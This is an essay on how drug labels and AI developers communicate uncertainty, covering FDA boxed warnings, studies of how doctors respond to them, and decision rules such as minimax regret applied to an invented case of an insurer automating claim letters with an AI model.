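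The label for Wegovy, Novo Nordisk's brand of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, lists as "indications" the uses for which the company has satisfied the FDA that the drug works, such as reducing excess weight in adults with obesity. American doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but the indications show them which uses are backed by evidence the FDA accepted. "Limitations of use" describe gaps in the evidence within those indications. Paloma Health's *Prescribing Information and Black Box Warning* reproduces a version of the label in which Novo Nordisk reports limited trial experience with patients who have had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. It is unknown whether Wegovy makes them more likely to get it again.

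The most serious risks go in a boxed warning, which the FDA introduced in 1979. According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, the FDA can require one on plausible evidence of a link to the harm, including evidence from animals, without proof that the drug causes it. Guideline Central's *SEMAGLUTIDE (WEGOVY) Drug Information* gives most of the text of Wegovy's warning, which concerns a type of thyroid tumour. Semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy, causes these tumours in rodents at doses comparable to those people take, but whether it does so in humans "is unknown". People with a personal or family history of one such cancer must not take the drug, and doctors should tell other patients which symptoms to watch for. Routine blood tests or scans are "of uncertain value" for finding a tumour early.

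A doctor who read only that the risk in humans is unknown would not know what to do. The rest of the boxed warning explains why anyone suspects a risk, who should avoid the drug, and which precaution may not help.

Other parts of the label use standard sentences. Above the table of side effects, manufacturers usually warn that rates from clinical trials "may not reflect the rates observed in practice" and that readers cannot directly compare them with rates from another drug's trials. If a trial included too few people over 65 to tell whether they respond differently from younger people, the company must say so. Manufacturers also often write that safety and effectiveness in children "have not been established".

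Many labels for new drugs state that there are "no available data" on use in pregnant women, then describe any animal studies. Until 2015, the FDA used letter grades for pregnancy risk. Grade C covered drugs that had harmed animal fetuses and had no adequate human studies, but also drugs that nobody had tested in pregnant animals or women. A doctor who saw a C could not tell which of the two applied, and the FDA replaced the letters with short written summaries.

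The right response to the same uncertainty can depend on why a patient takes the drug. According to the 2026 Wegovy label in the FDA's database, women who take the drug to lose weight should stop once they know they are pregnant. Women who take it for MASH, a liver disease that can cause scarring, may continue if the potential benefit justifies the potential risk to the fetus.

### Provisional approvals and later changes

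Wegovy's approval for MASH is provisional. The FDA granted it through accelerated approval after trials found improvements in the liver. NovoMedLink, the manufacturer's website for doctors, carries the standard notice that continued approval "may be contingent upon the verification and description of clinical benefit" in a further trial.

The notice does not estimate how often such trials fail, although past results could be counted. Wang and colleagues report that later trials found no benefit for about a quarter of the cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They also describe a provisional approval that lasted about 12 years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 because it raised the level of a hormone. A later trial found that the drug did not meaningfully reduce premature births, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2023.

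The manufacturer drafts the label, and the FDA reviews it, asks for changes and approves the result. The regulation reproduced in Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Subpart B* requires the manufacturer to update the text when new information makes it "inaccurate, false, or misleading". A company can strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and since 2007 the FDA has been able to order safety changes. Companies can respond quickly. FDA's *Supplement Approval* records that on 13 January 2026 the agency asked Novo Nordisk to change the Wegovy label, and the company filed the changes two weeks later.

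The FDA can also remove warnings. In 2009 it required a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, and ordered a trial to test for them. The trial enrolled about 8,000 smokers, half of them with a psychiatric disorder, and found no significant increase in serious psychiatric problems. The FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016.

Labels for new drugs have to describe unknowns because the trials behind them are small. Schwartz and Woloshin report a median trial of 14 weeks and about 450 patients in their slides, *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*. By the rule of three, a side effect could still affect up to one patient in 150 even if all 450 took the drug and none of them had it.

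### What gets lost before the label

FDA reviewers spend up to a year on a new drug and write reports that can run to hundreds of pages. These reports are public, so researchers can compare what the reviewers doubted with what the label tells doctors. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth Medical School, made this comparison in their article "Lost in Transmission". They wrote that in many cases "information gets lost between FDA review and the approved label", according to the school's press release about the article, *Prescription* (2009).

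Their main example was Zometa, which treats dangerously high calcium levels in cancer patients. Trials compared the approved dose of 4 mg with 8 mg. The higher dose worked no better, and 33% of the patients who took it died, compared with 19% at 4 mg. The label mentioned that 8 mg damaged the kidneys but left out the deaths. A doctor whose patient did not improve on 4 mg might consider doubling the dose, and would want to know about the deaths first.

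Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) describe further cases in *The Drug Facts Box*. The leader of the FDA's review team for the sleeping pill Rozerem wrote that the intended patients "do not seem to recognize any benefit" from it, but the label omitted this doubt. The label for Abilify as an add-on drug for depression stated that it was "superior to placebo" but did not give the size of the difference, 3 points on a 60-point scale.

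FDA guidance encouraged such omissions. It recommended giving less detail when a trial used a measure whose meaning in everyday practice is unclear, such as a depression score. An AI developer might leave out a benchmark score for the same reason. But a doctor who knows only that a drug is "superior" cannot tell whether the difference was 3 points or 30. Schwartz and Woloshin thought the FDA should give the figure and explain that its meaning is uncertain.

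A label can also state that an effect is unknown without saying that regulators suspect harm. When the FDA approved the weight-loss drug Belviq in 2012, similar drugs had already come off the market because they harmed the heart. The trials could not rule out a 20% increase in heart valve problems, and the FDA ordered a long trial to check for heart attacks and strokes. The label stated only that Belviq's effect on cardiovascular disease "has not been established", so a reader might have thought the drug was as likely to reduce such disease as to increase it. In their slides, Schwartz and Woloshin contrasted this wording with a sentence saying that the FDA had required the trial because of concerns that Belviq might increase cardiovascular disease.

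The trial found no increase in heart attacks or strokes. But 7.7% of the patients on Belviq developed cancer, compared with 7.1% on a placebo, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2020 at the FDA's request.

The first label for Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, was more direct. The FDA had approved the drug one year into two-year trials, and the label stated that safety and efficacy "beyond one year are unknown". The company soon withdrew the drug temporarily after two patients developed an often fatal brain infection. Doctors could learn from the label that a year of data was not enough to judge the drug's longer-term safety, although they could not have predicted the infection from it.

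### How often regulators' doubts reach doctors

Two critics chose these striking examples, but more systematic counts show the same pattern. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* (Davis, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) examined all 29 new cancer drugs that the European Union approved from 2017 to 2019, which had 32 approved uses in total. The European Medicines Agency's assessors had questioned the evidence for 31 of the 32 uses, and for eight they could not agree that the benefits outweighed the risks. These doubts rarely reached doctors or patients, apart from some concerns about whether the results applied to patients unlike those in the trials.

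Doctors received facts about the trials more often than doubts about them. The table shows for how many of the 32 approved uses each document contained the information.

| Information | Doctors' document | Public summary | Patient leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description of how the studies were designed | 31 | 24 | 0 |
| Whether there was evidence that the drug extended life | 23 | 4 | 0 |
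| Whether there was evidence that it improved quality of life | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second row does not separate uses with evidence of longer life from those without it. The public summaries mentioned survival for four of the seven uses with such evidence and for none of the 25 without it, so anyone who read several summaries would have seen only good news about survival.

The patient leaflets did not mention benefits, but nearly all of them described how the drug works in the body. According to the leaflet for Tecentriq, the drug "helps your immune system to fight your cancer". The main trial for one of its approved uses had not shown that it extended life. Patients could easily have mistaken the description of how the drug works for a trial result.

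*New Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025), a study led by Avi Cherla at the London School of Economics, made a similar count for 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2022. FDA reviewers had noted 213 uncertainties about the trials, and about half of them were important to the approval decision. Labels reported 26% of all the uncertainties and 48% of the important ones.

Caffrey (2025), in *Many Uncertainties With New Cancer Drugs Don’t Make it to FDA Label*, reports that labels included 56 of 213 uncertainties, and 51 of the 107 important ones. If those 51 are among the 56, the labels included only 5 of the 106 less important uncertainties. Companies and the FDA therefore do prioritize the important uncertainties, but they still leave out about half of them. Caffrey also reverses the finding in the article's opening, writing that labels left out 26% of the uncertainties, when they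 included 26%.

Schwartz and Woloshin founded a company connected with their proposal for better labels, and Woloshin co-authored both Cherla's study and the paper by Wang and colleagues. Most of this criticism therefore comes from one network of researchers, but anyone can repeat their counts because the regulators' reviews are public. AI developers do not publish a comparable list of their evaluators' doubts, so an outsider cannot count what a system card leaves out.

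### What patients do with a plain statement

Schwartz and Woloshin proposed the drug facts box, a one-page table of how often good and bad outcomes happen with and without a drug. In a trial they published with Gilbert Welch in 2009, 231 American adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which worked better. Of those whose advertisements included the box, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the ordinary advertisements.

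The difference is large, but the table format may not be the cause. Ordinary advertisements usually contain no figures on benefit, so the box gave readers information the other group lacked. *Risk communication in tables versus text* makes this objection to most research on such boxes, because few studies gave the comparison group the same facts in prose. The trial is stronger evidence that people can use figures on benefit than that the figures need to be in a table.

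An FDA advisory committee unanimously endorsed the box in 2009, and Congress asked the agency to consider it the following year. The FDA then said it needed another three to five years to study the evidence. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still cited the box as a model for how regulators could improve.

A second trial, from 2011, more directly tested ways to state what is unknown. Schwartz and Woloshin asked 2,944 American adults to choose between two imaginary cholesterol drugs. One had reduced heart attacks, and the other had only lowered cholesterol. Some participants also read, about the second drug, that it was "not known whether it will help patients feel better or live longer". Others read the same statement plus advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks. The participants then chose between two equally good heartburn drugs, one newly approved and one in use for eight years.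 This time the explanation was that rare but serious side effects may appear only after many people have taken a new drug.

Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* gives the results:

| Better-supported choice | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| The older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

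One or two sentences changed the drug choice of between 12 and 19 people in every hundred, and adding advice on what to do had no further effect. Labels for low-quality evidence had much smaller effects in the experiments on COVID-19 figures described earlier. One possible reason is that participants here could choose another drug, while readers of a doubtful figure had no alternative to it.

The sentences may also have corrected mistaken beliefs about FDA approval. In the same survey, 39% of participants thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects. But the researchers acknowledged that the choices were hypothetical (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011).

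### What doctors do with a boxed warning

Karen Lasser and colleagues searched the 2002 electronic records of 51 outpatient practices in the Boston area for prescriptions that went against a boxed warning, given the patient's other drugs, laboratory results or illnesses. Of the 324,548 patients who received any medicine, 2,354 (0.7%) had such a prescription.

That figure understates how often doctors prescribe against boxed warnings, because most of the patients it counts never received a drug with one. California Healthline's *Doctors Prescribe Treatments Despite Blackbox Warnings* reports that 33,778 did. Among them, the rate is about 7%, ten times as high. Patients aged 75 or over were more likely to receive a prescription that went against a warning, and the likelihood also varied with the number of medicines and illnesses a patient had.

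Such prescriptions harmed fewer than 1% of the patients who received them. Some doctors may have known about the warning and judged the risk acceptable for a particular patient, so going against a warning is not always a mistake. The records do not show how often this happened.

In *FDA drug prescribing warnings* (2006), Anita Wagner and colleagues studied insurance claims for 929,958 people in ten American health plans. Doctors almost never prescribed the forbidden drug combinations that the researchers checked. But when a warning called for a laboratory test before treatment, doctors started about half of the treatments without one. A doctor can obey the first kind of warning just by not prescribing a drug, while the second requires somebody to order a test, persuade the patient to have it and read the result.

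Compliance falls further when the task has to be repeated. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, could cause liver failure, and the FDA and the manufacturer sent doctors several letters asking them to test patients' livers every month. David Graham and colleagues found in 2001 that the share of patients tested before treatment rose from 15% to 45% after the letters, but fewer than 5% had all the recommended tests by their third month on the drug.

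Warnings about a familiar drug can also have almost no effect. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. Walter Smalley and colleagues studied three groups of patients taking cisapride before and after the change. The share who should not have been taking it fell by two percentage points in each group, from 26% to 24%, from 30% to 28%, and from 60% to 58%. The drug left the general American market in 2000.

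Lasser's team wanted warnings to be more specific and written in terms a computer can check, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study finds <1% of prescriptions that violate black box warnings*. A doctor's software could then compare each prescription with the patient's record. But software can give too many warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which did not matter for the patient.

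### The antidepressant warning

In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning on antidepressants for children and adolescents. It had pooled 24 trials involving more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, and no one in the trials died by suicide. The FDA let doctors keep prescribing the drugs but asked them to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch patients closely, especially in the first weeks.

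Doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants after the warning, but Elaine Morrato and colleagues found in 2008 that doctors did not see their young patients more often. The response also extended beyond the group at risk. Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) compared antidepressant use in 11 American health plans with the trend before the warnings. In the second year afterwards, use was 31% below the trend among adolescents and 14.5% below it among adults over 29, whom the warning did not cover.

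Researchers still disagree about whether this led to deaths. Lu's team found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, rose by 22% among adolescents, or about 2 more per 100,000. Deaths by suicide did not change. Catherine Barber and colleagues replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that other national data showed no rise. In 2020 Glen Spielmans and colleagues defended the warning, arguing that the trials behind it are stronger evidence than population trends, which many other factors can affect.

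A 2024 review led by Stephen Soumerai, one of Lu's co-authors, selected the 11 studies with the strongest designs. It concluded that depression diagnoses and treatment had fallen after the warnings, while poisonings and suicides had risen. Researchers could not randomly assign which doctors saw the warning, and news coverage reached doctors and parents at the same time as the warning did. The fall in treatment is well established, but it remains uncertain how the warnings affected suicide.

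The FDA's figures were accurate, and its advice was moderate. But prescribing less was easier than arranging more appointments, and a warning that omits the harm of untreated depression gives doctors and parents only the risk of prescribing. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to young adults and added a statement that depression itself increases the risk of suicide.

An AI developer's warning could mislead in the same way. If the developer reported that a model sometimes misreads handwritten amounts, an insurer might go back to processing every letter by hand, although tired claims handlers misread amounts too. The insurer would need to know how often the model and the handlers each make mistakes.

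### Which warnings doctors responded to

In 2012, Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk communications, covering 16 drugs or types of drug. A third of the studies were about antidepressants. Some warnings had a fast, strong effect, but many had a delayed effect or none.

- Warnings about one particular drug went with especially large falls in its use.
- Repeated warnings tended to have larger effects, though with a delay.
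- Doctors became less willing to start new patients on a drug, but changed less for patients already taking it.
- Advice to monitor patients produced only small, short-lived increases in monitoring, and use of the drug generally fell instead.
- Warnings about one group of patients often reduced use in others. According to *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a government summary of the review, the effect on people not at risk was the smaller one.

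These patterns do not prove that the features caused the response. The FDA is more likely to repeat a warning about a serious danger, and newspapers are more likely to report it. Doctors also switched to a similar drug more in some cases than in others.

Richard Morrow and colleagues (2022) give a better estimate of the average effect, using safety advisories from Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States. After 20 advisories that did not concern the dose, prescriptions were about 6% lower than expected without an advisory (95% confidence interval about 1% to 11%). The effect was not clearly different when advisories included explicit advice on prescribing. This agrees with the 2011 trial, where adding advice to the explanation had no further effect.

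Instructions may still be useful despite these two results, and they probably help most when the right response isn't obvious from the risk. The participants in 2011 could see for themselves that they should pick the other drug. But a doctor told only that a drug "causes tumours in rodents" would not guess that a family history of thyroid cancer matters.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Every Wegovy injection contains the same compound, and doctors cannot alter it, so Novo Nordisk can update the label with what it learns over years of use. AI developers have no such fixed product, because integrators modify their models and developers soon replace them.

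Drug trials also measure outcomes in people who have the disease the drug is meant to treat. The standard sentence about trial rates is a warning that rates may differ between those patients and others, but an AI developer may have tested its model only on school exams and programming problems. For a claims model, the nearest equivalent to a drug trial would be a test on real letters at several insurers, with the payments checked afterwards.

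Another difference is that a regulator oversees drug labels. The FDA sees the trial data, can refuse the company's wording and can order a new trial, as it did for varenicline and Belviq. Cancer drug labels still left out about half of the important uncertainties. AI developers write their own system cards, usually without approval from any outsider who has access to the underlying evidence, so there is little reason to expect them to leave out less.

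Doctors and integrators both stand between a manufacturer and the people affected, and the law can treat either as a knowledgeable intermediary. But a doctor decides about one patient at a time and cannot run a trial on her. The insurer's software team decides once for 20,000 letters a month and can test the model on old letters first. It can also respond to a warning about handwriting by programming the system to send every handwritten letter to a claims handler. Nobody then has to remember the warning each time, which removes one of the main reasons doctors failed to carry out monthly liver tests, provided the team reads the warning and the software can recognise handwriting.

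## How can an integrator decide when nobody can give a probability?

The insurer's software team has to choose a plan before it programs anything, and the developer may be unable to say how often the model will be wrong. The team can often decide without that figure. It needs to work out what each plan would gain or lose at different error rates, and to learn from the developer how high the rate could plausibly be.

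### Break-even error rates

All the figures in this case are invented. With 20,000 letters a month, an error rate of p means 20,000p wrong payments. Suppose that automating a letter saves £4 of a claims handler's time, and that a wrong payment costs £1,000 on average. If a handler reviews the model's answer, that costs £3 a letter and catches nine errors in ten. Compared with today's manual process, the monthly gains are:

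| Plan | Monthly gain |
|---|---|
| Full automation | £80,000 − £20,000,000p |
| Automation with human review | £20,000 − £2,000,000p |
| No deployment | £0 |

The sums ignore the mistakes that handlers make today, so they are somewhat unfair to the model.

Full automation and review gain the same amount when

80,000 − 20,000,000p = 20,000 − 2,000,000p

which gives p = 60,000/18,000,000, or about 0.33%. Review and no deployment are equal at p = 20,000/2,000,000, or 1%. Full automation is therefore best below 0.33%, review is best between 0.33% and 1%, and above 1% the insurer should not deploy the model. If the team knew only that the rate was between 0.5% and 0.9%, it could choose review at once, and a more exact figure would be worth nothing to it.

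### Expected value

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to pick the plan with the highest expected value. A plan's expected value is the sum of its monetary gains in each possible case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. A more general version replaces money with a measure of how much the decision-maker values each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this version as the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally.

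Suppose the developer's improved model makes no errors on 600 test letters. As calculated earlier, the true error rate on such letters could still be as high as 0.5%. One engineer, unsure how closely the insurer's letters resemble the test letters, considers rates of 0% and 0.5% equally likely. The expected value is then £30,000 a month for full automation and £15,000 for review. A colleague who puts an 80% chance on the higher rate gets £0 for full automation and £12,000 for review. The engineers agree about the test and the costs, but neither can show that the other's probabilities are wrong.

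### Two rules that need no probabilities

Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin, the team picks the plan whose worst result is best. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the gap between what a plan gains and what the best plan would have gained at the same error rate. The team finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan for which it is smallest.

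For a rate between 0% and 0.5%, the results are:

| Plan | Gain at 0% | Gain at 0.5% | Regret at 0% | Regret at 0.5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | £80,000 | −£20,000 | £0 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Human review | £20,000 | £10,000 | £60,000 | £0 | £60,000 |
| No deployment | £0 | £0 | £80,000 | £10,000 | £80,000 |

The team only needs to check the two ends of the range, because with gains like these the largest regret is always at one of them. Under the worst-case rule it would choose review, which gains at least £10,000. Under minimax regret it would choose full automation, because reviewing when it isn't needed could cost £60,000, while failing to review when it is needed could cost only £30,000.

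*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains why planners of power grids and flood defences often prefer minimax regret to the worst-case rule. If one possible disaster would be expensive whatever the planner did, the worst-case rule favours the option that does slightly better in that disaster, even if it does much worse in every other case. In the paper's tests on random problems with two scenarios and three options, minimax regret led to average costs about 4% lower than the worst-case rule did.

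### What one sentence about scope can change

Now suppose the developer adds that all 600 test letters were typed and that it has never tested the model on handwriting. A third of the insurer's letters are handwritten. The developer's engineers think the error rate on those could be as high as 5%, which would bring the rate across all letters to 2%.

| Plan | Gain at 0% | Gain at 2% | Regret at 0% | Regret at 2% | Largest regret |
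|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | £80,000 | −£320,000 | £0 | £320,000 | £320,000 |
| Human review | £20,000 | −£20,000 | £60,000 | £20,000 | £60,000 |
| No deployment | £0 | £0 | £80,000 | £0 | £80,000 |

The team moves from full automation to review under minimax regret, and from review to no deployment under the worst-case rule.

A more precise error rate for typed letters would have helped the team less than the statement about handwriting did. If the developer had tested 800 typed letters without an error instead of 600, the upper limit would have fallen from 0.5% to about 0.38%, and neither choice would have changed. The statement about handwriting contains no error rate, but it showed that the test did not cover a third of the team's letters.

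The team can also use the statement to find plans missing from the table. For example, it could send handwritten letters to claims handlers and have the model read only the typed ones, with human review. If sorting the letters costs little, this plan gains about £13,300 a month if the model makes no errors and about £6,700 if its error rate on typed letters is 0.5%. A team using the worst-case rule would now deploy the model.

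### Weaknesses of the rules

The 2% limit was a judgement, and the results depend on it. With the three original plans, a team that minimises regret chooses full automation if the upper limit is below about 0.67%, review if it is between 0.67% and 5%, and no deployment if it is above 5%. An engineer who refused to rule out a 15% error rate on handwriting would raise the overall limit to just above 5%.

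Anderson and Zachary found the same sensitivity in a real decision. In 2015 the operator of Britain's electricity system used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, but the two most extreme alone determined the answer, 47.8 gigawatts, and the other 17 could have changed considerably without affecting it. Planners who use this rule to avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities may therefore get an answer that depends on arbitrary extremes. A developer that gives an upper limit should explain how it chose that limit.

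A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. In the earlier example, the team chose full automation when the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 0.5%. Now a supplier offers a guarantee on the automated system, charging £70,000 a month and paying £1,500 for every wrong letter. With the guarantee, full automation gains £10,000 if there are no errors and £60,000 if the rate is 0.5%. The largest regrets become £80,000 for full automation without the guarantee, £60,000 for review and £70,000 for the guarantee. The team rejects the guarantee but switches to review because of it. A supplier who understood this could make an offer just to influence the choice.

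Some theorists think a robust choice rightly depends on which options are available, as Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*. This view is easier to accept when a new option is a real alternative than when someone has added it to manipulate the result.

### Asking when a plan would fail

Robust decision making starts from a plan and looks for the conditions that would make it fail. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), presented it as a way to choose actions now that hold up across many possible futures. The method has four steps:

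1. The people involved agree on goals, possible plans and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each plan performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. The group compares the plans' strengths and weaknesses, and often goes back to improve a plan.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used this method to test its 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 cases. In about 120 of them it failed, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the agency had estimated. Most of the uncertainties did not matter much by themselves. Costs were high when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached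 underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more severely than expected.

The agency could then prepare for that combination without agreeing on how probable it was. Analysts kept the plan's first steps but added a check every five years, with corrective action if supply fell too far behind demand. This reduced the number of failures to about 30.

Failure in 120 of 200 cases does not mean a 60% chance of failure, because the cases represent combinations of assumptions and nobody knows how probable each one is. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, worry that the method may bring probabilities back in, because a planner who prefers whichever plan fails in the fewest cases seems to be treating the cases as equally probable. They think the objection may have an answer. The insurer can avoid much of the problem by using the conditions for failure and ignoring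 the count.

For the claim letters, a spreadsheet would be enough. Full automation loses money when the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error exceeds the £4 saved on each letter. If an error costs £1,000, the threshold is 0.4%. If the model misreads 0.3% of typed letters, automation loses money once the model misreads more than 0.6% of handwritten ones. The team can then ask the developer for any evidence that the rate on handwriting is below 0.6%. The developer can truthfully answer that it has none, and the team can act on that answer.

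One weak point in the review plan is the assumption that handlers catch nine errors in ten. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. If handlers caught only half the errors, review would gain £20,000 − £10,000,000p, and either full automation or no deployment would be better at every error rate. The meta-analysis did not study insurance letters, but it gives the team a good reason to measure how many errors its handlers catch before relying on them.

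### Testing, starting small and keeping a way back

The team could also test the model on 600 of its own handwritten letters, which would cost £1,800 at £3 a letter. The team would find about 30 errors if the true error rate on handwriting were 5%, and one or two if it were 0.25%.

To see what the test is worth, suppose the rate across all letters is either 0.25% or 2%, and the test shows which. At 0.25%, the team would automate fully and gain £30,000 a month. At 2%, it would not deploy the model. Without the test, it might give up the £30,000 or risk losing £320,000. On expected value, the test pays for itself in the first month if the team puts the chance of the lower rate between 6% and 99.4%. Engineers with very different estimates within that range could therefore still agree to run the test.

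A test of 600 letters would probably miss the rare payment with two extra zeros. The team can protect against such payments, however often they occur, by having a handler approve every payment above, say, £5,000.

Starting small limits the damage from whatever the test misses. If the team automates 1,000 letters in the first month instead of 20,000, the worst loss in the table falls from £320,000 to £16,000. The team will learn the error rate only if someone checks those payments. Like the supply gap in the water agency's revised plan, the break-even rates can serve as thresholds for changing the plan, provided the team allows for the uncertainty in a small count of errors.

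*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a formal version, in which an AI system's authority rises or falls as validated evidence arrives. Its simulations include systems that are unreliable, noisy or improving. One experiment changes only the AI's reported confidence, to test whether this affects how much authority it receives. The insurer should likewise base any expansion of automation on whether checked payments were right, not on the model's confidence scores.

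A plan is also safer if the insurer can reverse it. In the tables, no deployment always gains £0, but only if the insurer still employs its claims handlers. If it dismisses them in the first month and discovers a 2% error rate in the third, it will have to keep paying for errors while it recruits and trains replacements. Keeping the handlers for a few months reduces the savings, but it is worth more the less the team knows about the error rate. Underpayments are also easier to reverse than overpayments, because the insurer can send a policyholder the rest of the money but may never recover an excess.

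### Can the team always give a probability?

Some theorists would say that the team had probabilities all along. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Two of the conditions are that the person can rank any two options and that, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. These sound like minimum requirements for being reasonable, and minimax regret can violate the second.

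Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as evidence arrives. A Bayesian would point out that a team choosing full automation over review acts as if it expected an average error rate below 0.33%, so it might as well write that belief down for others to challenge. The philosopher John Broome, quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, gives similar advice on climate policy: "do your best with probabilities and values".

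Savage derived probabilities from preferences a person already has, so a team that cannot rank full automation against review lacks the preference needed to derive a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports the philosopher Mark Kaplan's view that being undecided between two options differs from finding them equally good, and that indecision can be the right attitude when evidence is thin.

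Another reply is that a single probability expresses likelihood but not confidence. If you know two tennis players are evenly matched, you might give each a 50% chance of winning. You might also give 50% to each of two players you have never heard of, but it seems reasonable to bet only on the first match. Bayesians answer that the two beliefs differ in how they respond to evidence. Learning that one of the unknown players won yesterday would change your estimate a lot, while the same news about a familiar player would hardly change it. This explains why a test on handwriting is worth more than another test on typed letters, but not why someone who has to bet now should prefer the first match.

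Daniel Ellsberg made that preference famous in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think people are applying habits suited to bets that the other side may have rigged. If so, the caution is a mistake when the urn isn't rigged, but it may be sensible when a buyer deals with a developer that knows more and wants to make a sale.

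Acting on a single best guess can lose far more money if the guess is wrong than it gains if the guess is right. If the rate is 0.25%, as the team guesses, full automation gains £15,000 a month more than review, but if the rate is 2%, automation loses £300,000 more. A careful Bayesian would include the 2% case in the calculation, and a 5% chance of it is enough to make review the better choice. But the engineers may disagree about whether that chance is 1% or 20%, and the insurer has to make one decision. The encyclopedia describes a 1989 result which implies that if members of a group differ in both their probabilities and their values, a compromise between them can overrule a preference they all share.

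The team can avoid false precision by representing its belief as a range of probabilities. However, *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains that someone who starts with a wide enough range may fail to learn from good evidence. For example, if the team refused to rule out any error rate, however many letters it checked, it would never deploy anything.

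Ellsberg and others suggested a compromise that gives the best guess a weight w, reflecting confidence in it, and gives the worst case the remaining weight:

value = w × (gain at the best guess) + (1 − w) × (gain in the worst case)

With a best-guess error rate of 0.25% and a worst case of 2%, the team would choose full automation only if w were above about 95%. It would choose review if w were between about 57% and 95%, and no deployment if w were lower. In this example, 1 − w works in the calculation exactly as a probability of the worst case would. The team may still find it easier to discuss how much it trusts the developer's evidence than to estimate the chance of a 2% error rate.

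Other researchers have tried to connect such choices to the confidence grades that scientists already publish. Hill (2018) defends a theory of rational choice in which confidence in a belief has its own role, separate from probability. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, examines how a decision-maker could use the IPCC's grades in this way. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025), they defend a plan to make those grades more systematic against a critic who recommended that the IPCC not adopt it.

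A Bayesian needs the developer's statement about handwriting as much as anyone else. An engineer who believed that the 600 test letters were a fair sample of the insurer's post would assign almost no probability to a 2% error rate, because a model with that error rate would have only about a 1 in 180,000 chance of getting all 600 right.

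## How could a developer write down what it does not know?

The insurer changed its plan because the developer said it had never tested the model on handwriting, but the developer could easily have left that out. Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to make such statements routine, from a shared vocabulary for probabilities to a full written argument that a model is safe.

### A shared vocabulary for probabilities

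As the smallest change, AI developers could adopt the IPCC's terms, so that "likely" would mean 66–100% in a system card as it does in a climate report. Some AI safety researchers have suggested doing this and putting the range in brackets after each use of a term. In experiments, readers understood a term better when the numbers appeared beside it.

The suggestion came with the objection that the scale is too coarse for very small risks. The lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1%. Out of 20,000 letters a month, that could mean anywhere from none to 200. An error that adds two zeros to one payment in 20,000 would get the same label as an error in one letter out of 150. The developer could invent more terms for smaller risks, but "about 1 in 20,000" is shorter than a new definition and harder to misread.

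A shared vocabulary helps only a developer that already has a probability to report. The statement about handwriting contained none.

### Lists of what to report

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that anyone who tests a model report the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. An insurer could learn from the stated purpose alone that a test of medical questions was never meant to inform its decision.

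ISED also wants a confidence interval with almost every result. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. Each model would have to answer about 600 questions for a four-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual standard.

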